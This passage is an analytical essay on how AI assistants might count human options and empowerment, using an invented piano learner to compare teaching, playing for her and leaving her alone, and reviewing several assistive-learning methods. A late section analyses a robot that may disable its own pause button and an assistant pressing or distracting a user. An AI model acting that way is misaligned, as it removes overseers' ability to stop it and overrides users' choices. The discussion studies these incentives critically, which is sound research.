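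Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that results about a modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They add that usage logs can't supply these capabilities, because a log records what people did with the goals they had, whereas C concerns goals they may never have had. The problem is particularly bad for an unlearned skill. Before her first practice session, Ana has made no attempts to record, so a designer would have to rely on how other beginners have fared.

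Heitzig and Potham sketch one possible model of behaviour in which the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose actions that serve the goal. A number β sets how strongly they favour the better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost never make a mistake. Since β may differ from state to state, a designer could turn this into a learner model by letting β rise as Ana practises. The formulas also allow a constant β, which would give a fixed-skill model with realistic mistakes.

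The main advantage of power over capacity is that it accounts for mistakes. If Ana's action is the key she presses, capacity is 3 bits however badly she plays. With ζ = 2 and no discount, her power over the eight keys at 60% accuracy is log₂(8 × 0.6²), or 1.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a simple one-choice setting with ζ = 1, a perfectly rational person's power is at least as great as the capacity. This is not guaranteed for people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce power but not capacity.

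They also calculate how many options would give such a person the most power. More options give her more goals to reach but also more ways to go wrong, and with ζ = 2 her power is greatest at about e^β − 1 options. If Ana's 60% accuracy on eight keys reflects her β, her power peaks at nine or ten keys, and a twenty-key keyboard would give her less power than an eight-key one. For a pianist with 99% accuracy on eight keys, the peak is at nearly 700. This is a rather crude picture of piano playing, since a wrong note is more likely to be an adjacent key than one three octaves away, but it does mean that the same instrument can offer one person more options than another.

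### Counting skills the agent already has

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues base an artificial agent's empowerment on the skills it can carry out. They define a skill as a way of behaving that responds to events. Their system learns a collection of skills, and a classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent used. The more reliable its predictions, the higher the estimate of empowerment. The system also learns to move to positions with high estimates. In one simulation, a four-legged robot walks up to a ball, where it can use its skills to kick the ball in different directions.

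In a survival game with 22 possible achievements, such as making tools, the agent managed seven or eight per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods that explore without outside rewards. The agent's estimated empowerment rose steadily during training.

Potential empowerment, the quantity the system estimates, is defined as the maximum over every possible way of behaving, including those the agent hasn't learned. Its true value for a given position therefore stays the same throughout training. The average estimate rises during training partly because the agent spends more time in better positions. The estimate for a given position also improves, because it is a lower bound that the system builds from the skills it has so far.

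The definition and the estimate would treat Ana's tune differently. The definition counts it from the start, provided that the model allows her to press the keys or to learn. The estimate counts it only once she can play, as Nussbaum's definitions do. A designer who applied this method to people might see the difference as an approximation error and try to shrink it with more computing power. Doing so would steadily remove the only part of the method that distinguishes a learned skill from an unlearned one.

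Even the estimate is harder to make for a person than for an artificial agent, because a system can test its own agent's skills at any time, while an assistant mostly has to watch the person. A retired pianist who never plays while the assistant is watching would look exactly like Ana.

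## What each way of counting gives an assistant reason to do

Whichever measure a designer uses, the assistant has to decide whether to teach Ana, play for her or leave her alone. A small invented model illustrates how the credit for an unlearned skill affects that decision. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to add up and don't describe a real learner.

### Three totals to compare

Suppose the assistant plans over ten periods of perhaps a few days each. Ana has four options in each period, and playing the tune would be a fifth. Her score for a period is the number of options she has, and the assistant tries to maximize the total over the ten periods. While she can't play the tune, it adds a credit of w, between 0 and 1, to her score in each period.

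If the assistant leaves her alone and she never learns, she scores 4 + w each time, which makes 40 + 10w.

Lessons always succeed, but they take up time in two periods, so Ana has one fewer of her other options in each. She scores 3 + w in each of those two periods and 5 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 46 + 2w.

The assistant can instead play the tune whenever Ana asks during the first m periods. If we assume for now that this counts as a full option of hers, she scores 5 in each of those periods and 4 + w in each later period, for a total of 40 + m + w(10 − m).

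Subtracting the totals gives teaching's lead over the alternatives:

- over leaving her alone: 6 − 8w
- over playing for her: 6 − 8w − m(1 − w)

Teaching beats leaving only if w is below 0.75. Ana loses two options in total to the lessons, then gains 1 − w in each of the eight periods that follow, because the unlearned skill already counted as w. When w is 0.75, the gain is 8 × 0.25 = 2, which equals the loss.

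The table includes the credits that Ana's tune received earlier under the will test (0.09), the would-if-wanted test (0.54) and the could test (0.9).

| Credit w | Leave | Teach | Play for 3 periods | Play for 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 46 | 43 | 48 |
| 0.09 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| 0.54 | 45.4 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

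If an unlearned skill gets no credit, teaching Ana is better than playing for her when the playing would last fewer than six periods. If it gets full credit, teaching is the worst choice, because Ana is already counted as having the whole option, so lessons can't add to it and the practice takes something away from her. If practice took nothing away, teaching would tie with the other choices.

Giving talented people more credit for skills they haven't learned can deprive them of lessons, even if the designer meant it as a compliment. If one beginner's credit is 0.5 because she learns slowly and another's is 0.9 because she learns fast, the assistant has reason to teach the slow learner and not the fast one, even though the lessons would work equally well for both.

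A credit of zero still takes Ana's ability to learn into account. Her neighbour, who can't learn because of nerve damage, would score 40 without the assistant's playing, whatever anyone did. Ana can reach 46. The difference of 6 is the value of her option to learn, which the assistant finds by looking ahead to the periods in which she can play. A positive credit adds a further reward for the same prospect, whether or not she learns. At w = 0.5, Ana scores 45 if the assistant leaves her alone, including 5 points for a tune she never learns.

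All of this requires a learner model. A fixed-skill model in which Ana can't play predicts 3 + 3 + (8 × 4) = 38 for teaching her and 40 for leaving her alone, so an assistant using that model never teaches. A positive credit doesn't change this, because it adds 10w to both totals. The assistant plays for her whenever it can, because even one period of playing raises the predicted total to 41.

### Whether borrowed playing is Ana's option

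The totals for playing hold only if Ana has the option when someone else supplies the skill. In *External Capabilities*, Foster and Handy (2008) give a reason to think she does. They define an external capability as something a person can achieve through a direct connection with someone who has the ability or the access. A farmer with no internet connection may learn crop prices from a neighbour who has one, and someone who can't read may have a relative who reads aloud. A list of the farmer's options should therefore include knowing the prices. Foster and Handy are writing about relationships between people, so applying their idea to software extends it.

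In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) also treats other people's help as adding to freedom. During the 1940s Sri Lanka introduced free or subsidised food for everyone and expanded its medical services, and the death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand. Sen describes such public provision as increasing people's freedom to live long, although most of them didn't grow the food or provide the medical care themselves.

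G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" view of people, in which a good life has to come from their own choices and efforts. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, replies that Sen requires only that a person's preference decide what happens. Doctors who follow an unconscious patient's known wishes serve that patient's liberty, even though the patient does nothing. But an assistant that counted only what Ana could do unaided would be athletic in Cohen's sense. It would have as much reason to teach her plumbing as to teach her the tune, even if many good plumbers lived on her street.

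Pettit, however, accepts help only if Ana's preference decides the outcome, so she must get the tune if she asks for it and quiet if she doesn't. An assistant that played it every evening at eight would satisfy her only by luck.

The outcome also must not depend on somebody's favour. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, pays for his poor subjects' food, teachers and hospital treatment. They live well, and he will probably go on paying. Pettit still denies that they have the capability to live well, because the ruler is free to stop at any time. In a worse version, they have to flatter him and his favourites to keep the money coming.

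The number m doesn't capture this worry. It is 10 whether a contract obliges the company to provide Ana's assistant or the company could withdraw it at any moment but certainly won't. The model gives 50 in both cases, but Pettit would count them differently. However, he also says that dependence on favour comes in degrees, and accepts that helpers may be under a person's control if she can dismiss them for ignoring what she wants. If Ana could change suppliers within the hour, her position would be much better than that of the potentate's subjects.

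A binding promise would help too. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple setting with one perfectly rational person, their robot does at least as well if it commits in advance to how it will behave, because the person can then plan around it. If an assistant bound itself to play until the party, Ana could rely on that, provided the promise also bound the company.

All this supports counting borrowed playing when the outcome is that the family hears the tune, but not when the outcome is that Ana plays. Nussbaum's surrogates exercise abilities for people who can't develop them, and Ana can learn to play.

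### What follows if it isn't

If the assistant's playing doesn't count, playing for Ana gives the same total as leaving her alone, 40 + 10w. The assistant then teaches her whenever w is below 0.75, even if it could play for all ten periods and that would delight her.

The calculation doesn't include what Ana wants. Suppose she has decided against learning and would rather keep her evenings free. If unlearned skills get zero credit, the assistant would still gain 6 points by getting her to take the lessons, so it would have a reason to press her. Pettit finds "something appalling" in forcing people to function well instead of making it possible for them to do so. Forcing Ana to practise seems open to the same complaint, even though it is meant to give her more choice later.

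A designer could restrict the assistant to offering lessons. That would help, but if Ana accepts with probability a, the expected total at zero credit is 40 + 6a, so the assistant can still raise the total by making the offer hard to refuse.

The borrowed option can also be counted in part. If it is worth half an option, ten periods of playing bring the total at zero credit to 45, and teaching wins by one point. Over ten periods, the two break even when the borrowed option is worth 0.6 of an option. The arithmetic doesn't determine the right value. A designer might set it low for a service that often fails and high for one that a contract guarantees, or might keep two lists, one of what Ana can get others to do for her and one of what she can do herself.

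The assistant can also combine playing and teaching. Foster and Handy suggest that an external capability may tide someone over while they build their own, or may discourage them from building it, but leave open which effect is stronger. The model allows for both. If the assistant teaches Ana for two periods and also plays on request during them, she scores 4, 4 and then 5 eight times, for a total of 48. At zero credit, this beats teaching alone, and it beats playing alone unless the playing lasts at least eight periods.

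Suppose the assistant plays for a while before it starts the lessons, and stops playing once they begin. As long as there is time to finish the lessons within the ten periods, the total is 46 + 2w whether they begin in the first period or the sixth. If nobody played for Ana while she waited, each period of delay would lower the total by 1 − w. Playing for Ana in the meantime therefore removes the assistant's reason to start the lessons sooner.

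Some help teaches as a by-product. Foster and Handy mention a mother who keeps her children healthy by teaching them good habits, which they can later maintain on their own. An assistant that played slowly and lit up each key might similarly teach Ana a little about how to play by herself.

### If she would learn anyway

So far Ana has learned nothing when left alone. Suppose instead that she would teach herself with probability q, taking the same two periods and giving up the same options. Leaving her alone then has the same result as teaching with probability q, so teaching's lead shrinks to

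(1 − q)(6 − 8w).

At zero credit, an assistant that is two-thirds sure she will learn by herself gains only 2 points by teaching her. If it can help in another way worth 3 points, it should do that instead. The break-even credit is still 0.75, because q changes the size of the lead but not its sign.

With full credit, Ana's own practice counts as a loss. Leaving her alone gives a total of 50 − 2q, because she gives up two options to acquire something that was already counted. If hearing the assistant play would put her off practising, the assistant raises her score to 50 by playing. It therefore has a reason to distract her from learning, which is surely the opposite of what a designer who gave full credit out of respect for her potential intended.

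At zero credit, the same discouragement is a reason not to play. If it would stop her from teaching herself, playing for m periods gives 40 + m, and leaving her alone gives 40 + 6q. If q is 0.8, leaving her alone is better unless the playing lasts at least five periods.

Even here, leaving Ana alone is never better than teaching her at zero credit, because the two routes to the skill are equally demanding and have the same results. Some people get more from working out a tune themselves, or don't want an assistant in the room. The model leaves this out, and it could easily be worth more than a point or two.

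### If she starts as a pianist

Suppose now that Ana can already play. She has five options in every period, for a total of 50, and the assistant's playing adds nothing as long as she can do it herself. But if the assistant does play for m periods, she may stop practising and have lost the skill by the time it stops. Each of the remaining periods then scores 4 + w instead of 5, and the loss is

(1 − w)(10 − m).

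If the assistant plays for five periods, she loses 5 points at zero credit and 2.5 at a credit of one half. At full credit she loses nothing, because she could relearn any skill she has forgotten. How quickly people lose skills is an empirical question, but an assistant that gives full credit would have no reason to take the answer into account.

A fixed-skill model also misses the loss. It describes Ana as a pianist throughout, so it forecasts 50 whether or not the assistant takes over. The error gets worse if somebody later updates the model. Once she has lost the skill, partly because the assistant played for her, a new assessment would correctly describe her as unable to play. The model would then treat this inability as permanent, so playing for her would seem to add a point in every period and lessons would seem to waste two.

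A short horizon can have a similar effect. When m is 10, the formula gives a loss of zero at any credit, because the count ends just as the assistant stops playing, even though Ana may then be unable to play for years.

An assistant could guard against such losses without pushing lessons on people by using the measure as a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could help a person with whatever the person currently wants, as long as it does not let human power fall in the long run below its present level. In the ten-period model at zero credit, the limit for Ana the pianist is 50. Playing for five periods while her skill disappears gives 45, so the assistant may not do it. For Ana the beginner the limit is 40, and teaching, playing and leaving her alone all meet it, so she can choose among them.

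The limit works only with a sensible credit and a learner model. At full credit, the beginner's limit is also 50 and lessons come to only 48, so the assistant would have to refuse to teach her even if she asked. With a fixed-skill model, lessons come to 38 against a limit of 40, so it would again have to refuse.

### Counting and logarithms

There is a respectable case for simply counting options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that three plausible assumptions lead to it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets them out:

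- Every set with only one option offers the same amount of freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

Anyone who accepts all three, and whose comparisons are consistent, must rank sets by the number of options in them. Foster also points out that this number can be written as a sum, with a 1 for each option a person has and a 0 for each one she lacks, and that this suggests an extension to "fuzzy" sets of options. The credit w is one such fuzzy entry.

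Foster thinks the third assumption is too strong. If removing a shared option is allowed to change the ranking, and an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, then one can also count options only up to some maximum. If that maximum is four, a fifth option adds nothing, and teaching Ana gives 3 + 3 + (8 × 4) = 38. This is the same total as in the fixed-skill forecast, even though here she learns to play.

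Counting also leaves out which options Ana would choose. Foster describes an alternative that values a set by its best option. Under that rule, the tune is worth nothing to her if baking is her favourite contribution to the party and always will be. Another alternative allows for uncertainty about her tastes. It treats one set as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every preference she might turn out to have. The tune would matter again, because she might come to like playing best. But somebody would have to list those possible preferences, and empowerment was supposed to avoid most of that work.

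Counting options and taking the logarithm of their number rank the sets within a period identically, because a larger number has a larger logarithm, so none of this decides between the two methods. They differ once the assistant adds up several periods, because it then has to weigh a loss in one against a gain in another. If one period goes from four options to three and another goes from four to five, the total count stays the same, but the total in bits falls, because the loss is 0.42 and the gain is only 0.32.

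Heitzig and Potham's assistant would weigh the loss even more heavily. They want it to avoid periods in which people have little power, even if later periods would make up for them. For a single person, with no discounting and the relevant parameters set to 1, their objective amounts to minimizing the sum of 1/n over all periods, where n is the number of options in each period.

| Score for a period with n options | Teaching beats leaving if w is below | At w = 0, teaching beats playing if the playing lasts fewer than |
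|---|---|---|
| n | 0.75 | 6 periods |
| log₂ n | 0.71 | 5.4 periods |
| −1/n | 0.66 | 4.7 periods |

The thresholds in the table therefore depend on the method, as do the expressions 6 − 8w and (1 − w)(10 − m). Other results hold for any score that rises with the number of options. At full credit, lessons reduce Ana's options in two periods and never increase them, so teaching comes last. The same is true in a fixed-skill model that describes her as unable to play. Losing a skill also leaves the score unchanged at full credit under every method, because 4 + 1 equals 5.

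Logarithms make Ana's starting point relevant. In a simple count, teaching leads leaving by 6 at zero credit whether she has four other options or forty. In bits, the lead is 1.75 with four other options and about 0.21 with forty, so the assistant has more reason to teach people who can do little else. That seems right up to a point, but at the extreme it goes badly wrong. If Ana had only one other option and the lessons took it away, she would have none for two periods. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no later gain could make up for it. (Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring every state to satisfy at least one possible goal.)

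The parameter η in their objective controls how strongly the assistant avoids ups and downs over time. The row for −1/n uses η = 1, and Heitzig and Potham used 1.1 in their 2025 experiment. If η were above about 4.3, the assistant would never teach Ana the tune, because the two periods with three options would outweigh the eight with five. So a high η, which is meant to protect people from periods of low power, would also keep them from learning anything that takes time.

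### Would Heitzig and Potham's assistant teach?

The model gives some support to Heitzig and Potham's intuition that their system would teach useful skills. In the earlier example, their power formula gave Ana's unlearned tune a credit of 0.086, far below every threshold in the table. An assistant that could only teach her or leave her alone would therefore teach her.

They also describe a mechanism that could produce this. If β, which sets how strongly a person favours the better actions, varies from state to state, the robot has an incentive to seek states where β is high. Practice could raise β, but so could sleeping well, so this isn't specifically a reason to teach.

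Their framework lets a person's behaviour depend on what the robot has done before, provided that the state of the world keeps a trace of it. Last week's lesson can therefore affect how Ana plays today only if the designer has made her skill part of the state. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. A model that overestimated Ana's playing would be convenient because it would raise her apparent power without lessons.

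The intuition is weakest when the assistant can do the job itself. Heitzig and Potham include the robot's own behaviour when they calculate a person's chance of reaching a goal, so its help counts. If a reliable assistant plays the tune on request, the family is nearly certain to hear it even if Ana never takes a lesson. The assistant then has little reason to teach Ana unless the list of possible goals includes her playing the tune herself.

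Looking further ahead doesn't give the assistant a reason to make Ana independent of it if it expects to be able to play until the end of the count. At zero credit, playing beats teaching by 4 points whether the count covers ten periods or a thousand. Two of those points come from the options Ana gives up during the lessons, and two from the periods in which she would otherwise already have had the tune.

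### Planning for the assistant to fail

Heitzig and Potham propose making the assistant assume that, at every step, there is a small chance it will break down, temporarily or for good, and do nothing. They would add this assumption to whatever model of the world the assistant has learned, and they expect it to discourage the assistant from letting people depend on it too much.

To test this in the model, suppose that the assistant has a fixed chance of stopping for good after each period, that one lesson is useless without the other, and that the unlearned tune gets no credit. At a 10% chance of failure, the assistant can expect to play for 6.5 periods, so playing gives 46.5. Teaching gives 45.3, a little less than before, because the assistant may fail between the lessons. At 20%, playing gives 44.5 and teaching gives 44.6. Teaching is better only when the chance of failure is above about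 18.5%, which would make the assistant very unreliable.

Over a hundred periods, the assistant has reason to teach Ana if the chance of failure in each period is above about 1 in 1,200. This threshold is much lower than the one for ten periods because the lessons have the same downside, but a failure can now leave her without the tune for a very long time. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor. With γ at 0.99, as in their 2025 experiment, that means more than 1% per step. In the undiscounted model, a 1% chance of failure is far too low to give the assistant reason to teach her over ten periods, but far higher than necessary over a hundred.

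The designer chooses this rate, so it needn't match how often the assistant fails. It could be higher for skills people would badly need in an emergency, such as reading a map in fog, and lower for skills such as playing party tunes.

The proposal makes no difference at full credit, where Ana counts as having the tune whether the assistant works or not. With a fixed-skill model, if the assistant expects to fail, playing for her becomes less valuable, but lessons become no more valuable. The proposal also gives the assistant a reason to leave behind anything that works without the assistant, whether or not it is a skill. If the goal is for the family to hear the tune, a recording would do, and it would take a minute to make instead of two periods.

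Heitzig and Potham also consider assuming that the assistant might start acting at random, or even try to *minimise* people's power. A skill offers less protection against that than against a breakdown. Ana could still play if the assistant stopped working, but an assistant trying to minimise her power might lock the keyboard away.

How much Ana can do by herself also matters for whether the assistant lets her switch it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button. A working button gives the person an extra choice, but they lose the robot's help while it is paused. In this analysis, the robot usually leaves the button working unless the person is too likely to press it or would lose too much power by doing so. In one calculation, where the person has 100 bits of power when the robot is active and 90 when it isn't, the robot keeps the button working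 only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

In Heitzig and Potham's approximation for cases like this, the highest acceptable chance is roughly one divided by the number of bits the person would lose. If lessons raised the person's unaided power from 90 bits to 98, the robot would tolerate a chance of about one half. Their formula implies that such a robot is more willing to let people pause it when they can manage without it, though they don't draw this conclusion about teaching themselves.

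## Assistants designed around human learning

In the ten-period model, the assistant can compare teaching with playing because its designer has described how Ana learns. Ellis and colleagues trained their programming assistant in 2025 with a method called Empower, which does not describe how the programmer learns. Empower divides the work by what is predictable, so the assistant writes the routine text and leaves the decisions to the programmer. Two methods from 2026, Proximal State Nudging and Learning to Coach, divide the work by what the person could learn.

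### Writing the predictable part

Empower starts from a collection of finished programs. The training procedure picks a random point in a program, and a language model estimates the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that follows. The procedure multiplies these probabilities together and finds the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. It then trains the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

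If every token has a probability of 98%, a threshold of 80% allows 11 tokens and a threshold of one in sixteen allows 137. Ellis and colleagues used roughly the first threshold in their main simulations and the second with people. When the program could continue in several ways, the tokens' combined probability falls quickly, so the assistant stops.

Predictable text carries little information about what the programmer wants, so programmers give up almost no effective empowerment when they let the assistant write it.

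In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one small model as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. In the study with 18 people, each participant worked alone on a problem for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Most preferred Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower's suggestions were also fewer (about 208 per person, compared with 333) and about half as long.

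Ellis and colleagues did not test how well anyone programmed alone afterwards, so the study provides no evidence about learning either way. One of their measures for the simulations penalizes writing. It multiplies the score of a correct program by 0.999 raised to the power of 0.1 for each token the person reads plus 0.5 for each token the person writes. A correct program of 200 tokens scores 0.98 if the person only reads it and 0.90 if they write it all. This penalty is reasonable for someone who just wants the program, but writing those tokens may be a student's whole reason for doing the exercise.

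The method causes difficulty for novices because it uses a language model to judge what is predictable. A loop over a list is easy for the model to predict and routine for any experienced programmer, but a student in the first week of a course may need to write twenty of them before it becomes easy, and the assistant would offer to finish each one. Similarly, the left-hand part in many simple tunes repeats the same few chords. An assistant that played those chords and left Ana to choose the melody would suit a composer but not Ana, who has to learn the left-hand part.

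Piano teachers often do the reverse and assign scales and arpeggios, which are highly predictable. This kind of teaching inspired Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*. They note that work on shared control, where a person and a machine steer together, generally assumes that the person's way of acting is fixed. Their system divides expert performances into short recurring skills, identifies the ones a student lacks and builds drills that repeat them. They tested it on parking a simulated car with an awkward joystick and on writing Balinese script. Practising the separate skills improved performance by around 40% compared with practising the whole task, and drills tailored to each student added up to 25% more.

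None of this shows that Empower harms novices. Reading a correct loop may teach a student something, and skipping the routine parts leaves more time for decisions, which also take practice. But the method applies the same threshold to everyone. The assistant could instead complete only text that a given student could already have written without help, though it would then need an estimate of that student's skill.

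### Steering people towards what they can learn

Ordinary shared control blends a person's steering with an expert controller's and aims for good driving while the help lasts. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, add a second aim, which is to bring the person into situations where they can learn. They estimate how much a situation offers as

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward alone.

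The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not yet alone. With or without help, a person does well in an easy situation and badly in a hopeless one, so the difference help makes should be largest somewhere in between. The system rescales this difference to a number from 0 to 1.

A planner then considers several short courses of action and gives each one the score

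w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward.

The assistant takes the first step of the best plan, then plans again. Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Their full method also multiplies the expert's share of control by one minus the learnability, so the expert has less control where learnability is high. If the expert normally has 80% of the control and the learnability is 0.75, its share drops to 20%, which makes it easier for the person to see the effects of their own steering.

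The first test used simulated students, programs that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft. After 90 practice attempts, the system rated positions directly below the craft's starting point as low in learnability because they were too easy, and positions far off to one side as low because they were too hard. After 300 attempts, students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed more often without help than students trained with any of three other forms of assistance. They also did better than students who had practised alone, and crashed much less while practising. The help was weak, with an assistance level of 0.1, because stronger help did not improve assisted landings and made the students worse on their own.

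Sixty people, mostly university students, then took part in two driving studies. Each study had 30 participants, with ten assigned to each of three ways of practising. In the racing study, they drove two laps alone, two practice laps, then two more alone, with instructions to finish as quickly as possible. In the parking study, they made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, then four more alone, including two from an unfamiliar angle. The table compares the Proximal State Nudging group with the other two groups.

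| Measure | Compared with ordinary shared control | Compared with practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: improvement in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but not clearly beyond chance | Larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly few | About half as many |
| Parking: improvement from familiar angles | Larger, but weak evidence | Larger, but weak evidence |
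| Parking: improvement from an unfamiliar angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Clearly fewer |

The comparison with ordinary shared control is encouraging, although the multiples of five and seven could reflect only a modest improvement if the other group barely improved. The comparison with practising alone is more mixed. The racing drivers were told only to be quick, and practising alone improved their speed the most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the drivers who practised alone may have concentrated on lap time at the expense of other aspects of good driving. That may be true, but it makes the result depend on what counts as driving well. A beginner who practises alone might similarly learn to play a tune quickly but with bad fingering.

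Only the racing study tested the trade-off between learning and task reward with people. In the parking study, the task reward was constant, so the planner guided people to the starting position with the highest learnability. In both studies, the estimates came from earlier novice drivers and stayed fixed for the hour, so they could not adjust as a driver improved.

### Help that is too strong

Learnability measures how much a person's performance improves with help, not how much it would improve with practice. Whether the two agree depends on how strong the help is. Suppose a keyboard can help Ana either by lighting up the next key or by correcting every wrong note before it sounds. The invented scores below show the share of notes that come out right.

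| Piece | Alone | With lights | Gap | With correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nursery rhyme she knows | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The party tune | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A concerto | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |

The gap is largest for the party tune when the assistant uses the lights, as Vygotsky's idea would suggest, but largest for the concerto when it uses full correction, even though Ana has almost no chance of learning anything useful there by the party. An assistant that can do everything perfectly assigns the highest learnability to whatever the person does worst. It would therefore steer Ana towards the concerto and then withdraw most of its help because the learnability was so high.

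Ana's neighbour with nerve damage is an even clearer case. Full correction would produce a large gap for almost every piece, even though practice could never close it.

People in the driving studies learned even though the help was strong, with the expert's share at 80%. But a novice can make some progress on a tight corner in a few laps, so these studies didn't include anything comparable to the concerto. A designer could reduce the risk by using only weak help to estimate learnability. The designer could also check whether the gap shrinks after practice, and lower the estimate if it doesn't. The most direct method would be to measure how much people's unassisted performance improves with practice in each situation, but this would require many learners and repeated tests.

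### Rewarding what the learner can do alone

Learning to Coach, a method from *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* by Wei Wang and colleagues, explicitly models how practice changes skill. The paper treats coaching as a game in which the learner and the coach have different goals. The learner wants to do the task well and is happy to accept help. The coach's goal is the "value of independence", the reward the learner would go on to earn if the coach left now.

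Applied to Ana, this aim gives no credit for the tune until she can play it, and never counts the assistant's playing as hers. Teaching had its clearest lead in the ten-period model under these conditions. The aim also leaves out whether she wants to learn. That is harmless in a study where participants have come to be coached, but would be a problem in an assistant for daily life.

This method represents a learner's skill as a hidden number between 0 and 1. After a success, skill may rise or fall. A rise is most likely for novices, and a fall becomes less likely as skill grows. Skill may also rise after a failure, more often for skilled learners. Wang and colleagues built these patterns into the simulation as assumptions about learning.

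Under these assumptions, the coach has a reason to treat people differently. Suppose a novice's skill rises after 10% of successes and 2% of failures, while an advanced learner's rises after 3% of successes and 8% of failures. Suppose also that both succeed 80% of the time with a lot of help and 30% of the time with little.

| Learner | Chance of improving with a lot of help | Chance of improving with little help |
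|---|---|---|
| Novice | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Advanced | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The coach should therefore help the novice and step back for the advanced learner.

Calculating the value of independence takes a lot of computation, because at every moment the computer would have to simulate a future in which the coach has gone. Wang and colleagues instead reward the coach for the change in skill since the previous step. This comes close to rewarding the skill level, because the changes sum to the final level minus the starting level. If a learner's skill goes from 0.2 to 0.3, drops to 0.25 and then rises to 0.5, the changes of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.25 sum to 0.3. Since the coach can't affect the starting level, the coach with the largest total also leaves the learner with the highest final skill.

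The same holds if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, the total is

(1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later skill levels) − γ × (starting level),

so ranking coaches by skill gained over an unlimited period gives the same order as ranking them by discounted skill levels. It is important that losses count against the coach. If only gains counted, it could earn more by letting Ana forget the tune and then teaching it to her again.

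A higher skill level still has to mean better performance alone. Wang and colleagues prove that if one coach gives learners at every level at least as good a chance of moving up as another coach does, it also does at least as well on the value of independence, averaged over a fixed set of starting situations. The proof assumes that more skilled learners perform no worse alone and that nobody loses skill. Their simulated learners can lose skill, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs further conditions in that case. Equal gains in skill may also differ in value. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 might enable Ana to reach the end of the tune, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 might only make her playing smoother, yet the coach receives the same reward for both.

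Thirty-three people, most of whom had never flown a drone, took part in a test of the coach. They steered a simulated racing drone through 12 gates while the computer controlled the thrust and pitch. They flew two laps alone, then up to 15 laps with one of three coaches (about 40 minutes), then two more laps alone. Since nobody can observe a real pilot's skill directly, the coach estimated it from how quickly the pilot passed each gate. It also used regular laps without help so that its assistance wouldn't distort the estimate.

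| Coach | Average reduction in lap time | Average reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Copilot that intervenes as little as possible | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

Each p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the coaching period had made no real difference. The evidence that pilots improved with Learning to Coach is strong. The evidence that they improved more than the other pilots is weaker. All the direct comparisons favoured Learning to Coach, but their p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, and a clearer answer would have been hard to get with only 11 people in each group.

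The study also had no group that practised without a coach. This comparison would have been valuable because, in the racing study, the group without a coach improved its lap times more than the group with Proximal State Nudging. Neither the driving studies nor the drone study tested people again days or weeks later. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that success with an assistant can conceal excessive dependence, and that researchers should measure whether skills persist after the assistance ends. The final unassisted laps partly meet this standard, but they don't show whether skills that last 40 minutes would last six weeks.

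### What a learner model has to estimate

An assistant that teaches Ana has to infer her skill from her playing, which can improve for reasons other than a gain in skill. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, found that pupils got 68.7% of their responses right in the first tenth of a song and 74.3% in the last. The study attributes this improvement to warming up. An assistant that mistook a similar improvement in Ana's playing for lasting skill would overestimate how well she would play the next morning.

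Educational software often separates skill from performance by knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. In its basic form, a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and the model needs four probabilities:

- that the learner knew the skill at the start
- that they learn it on any given attempt
- that they answer correctly by luck without knowing it
- that they slip and answer wrongly despite knowing it

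Suppose an app tests Ana on reading music, and the four probabilities are 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. If she answers the first question correctly, the estimated chance that she already knew the skill rises from 20% to 53%. The estimated chance that she knows it after the attempt is 58%, because she may have learned from it. If she answers wrongly, the corresponding figures are 3% and 13%.

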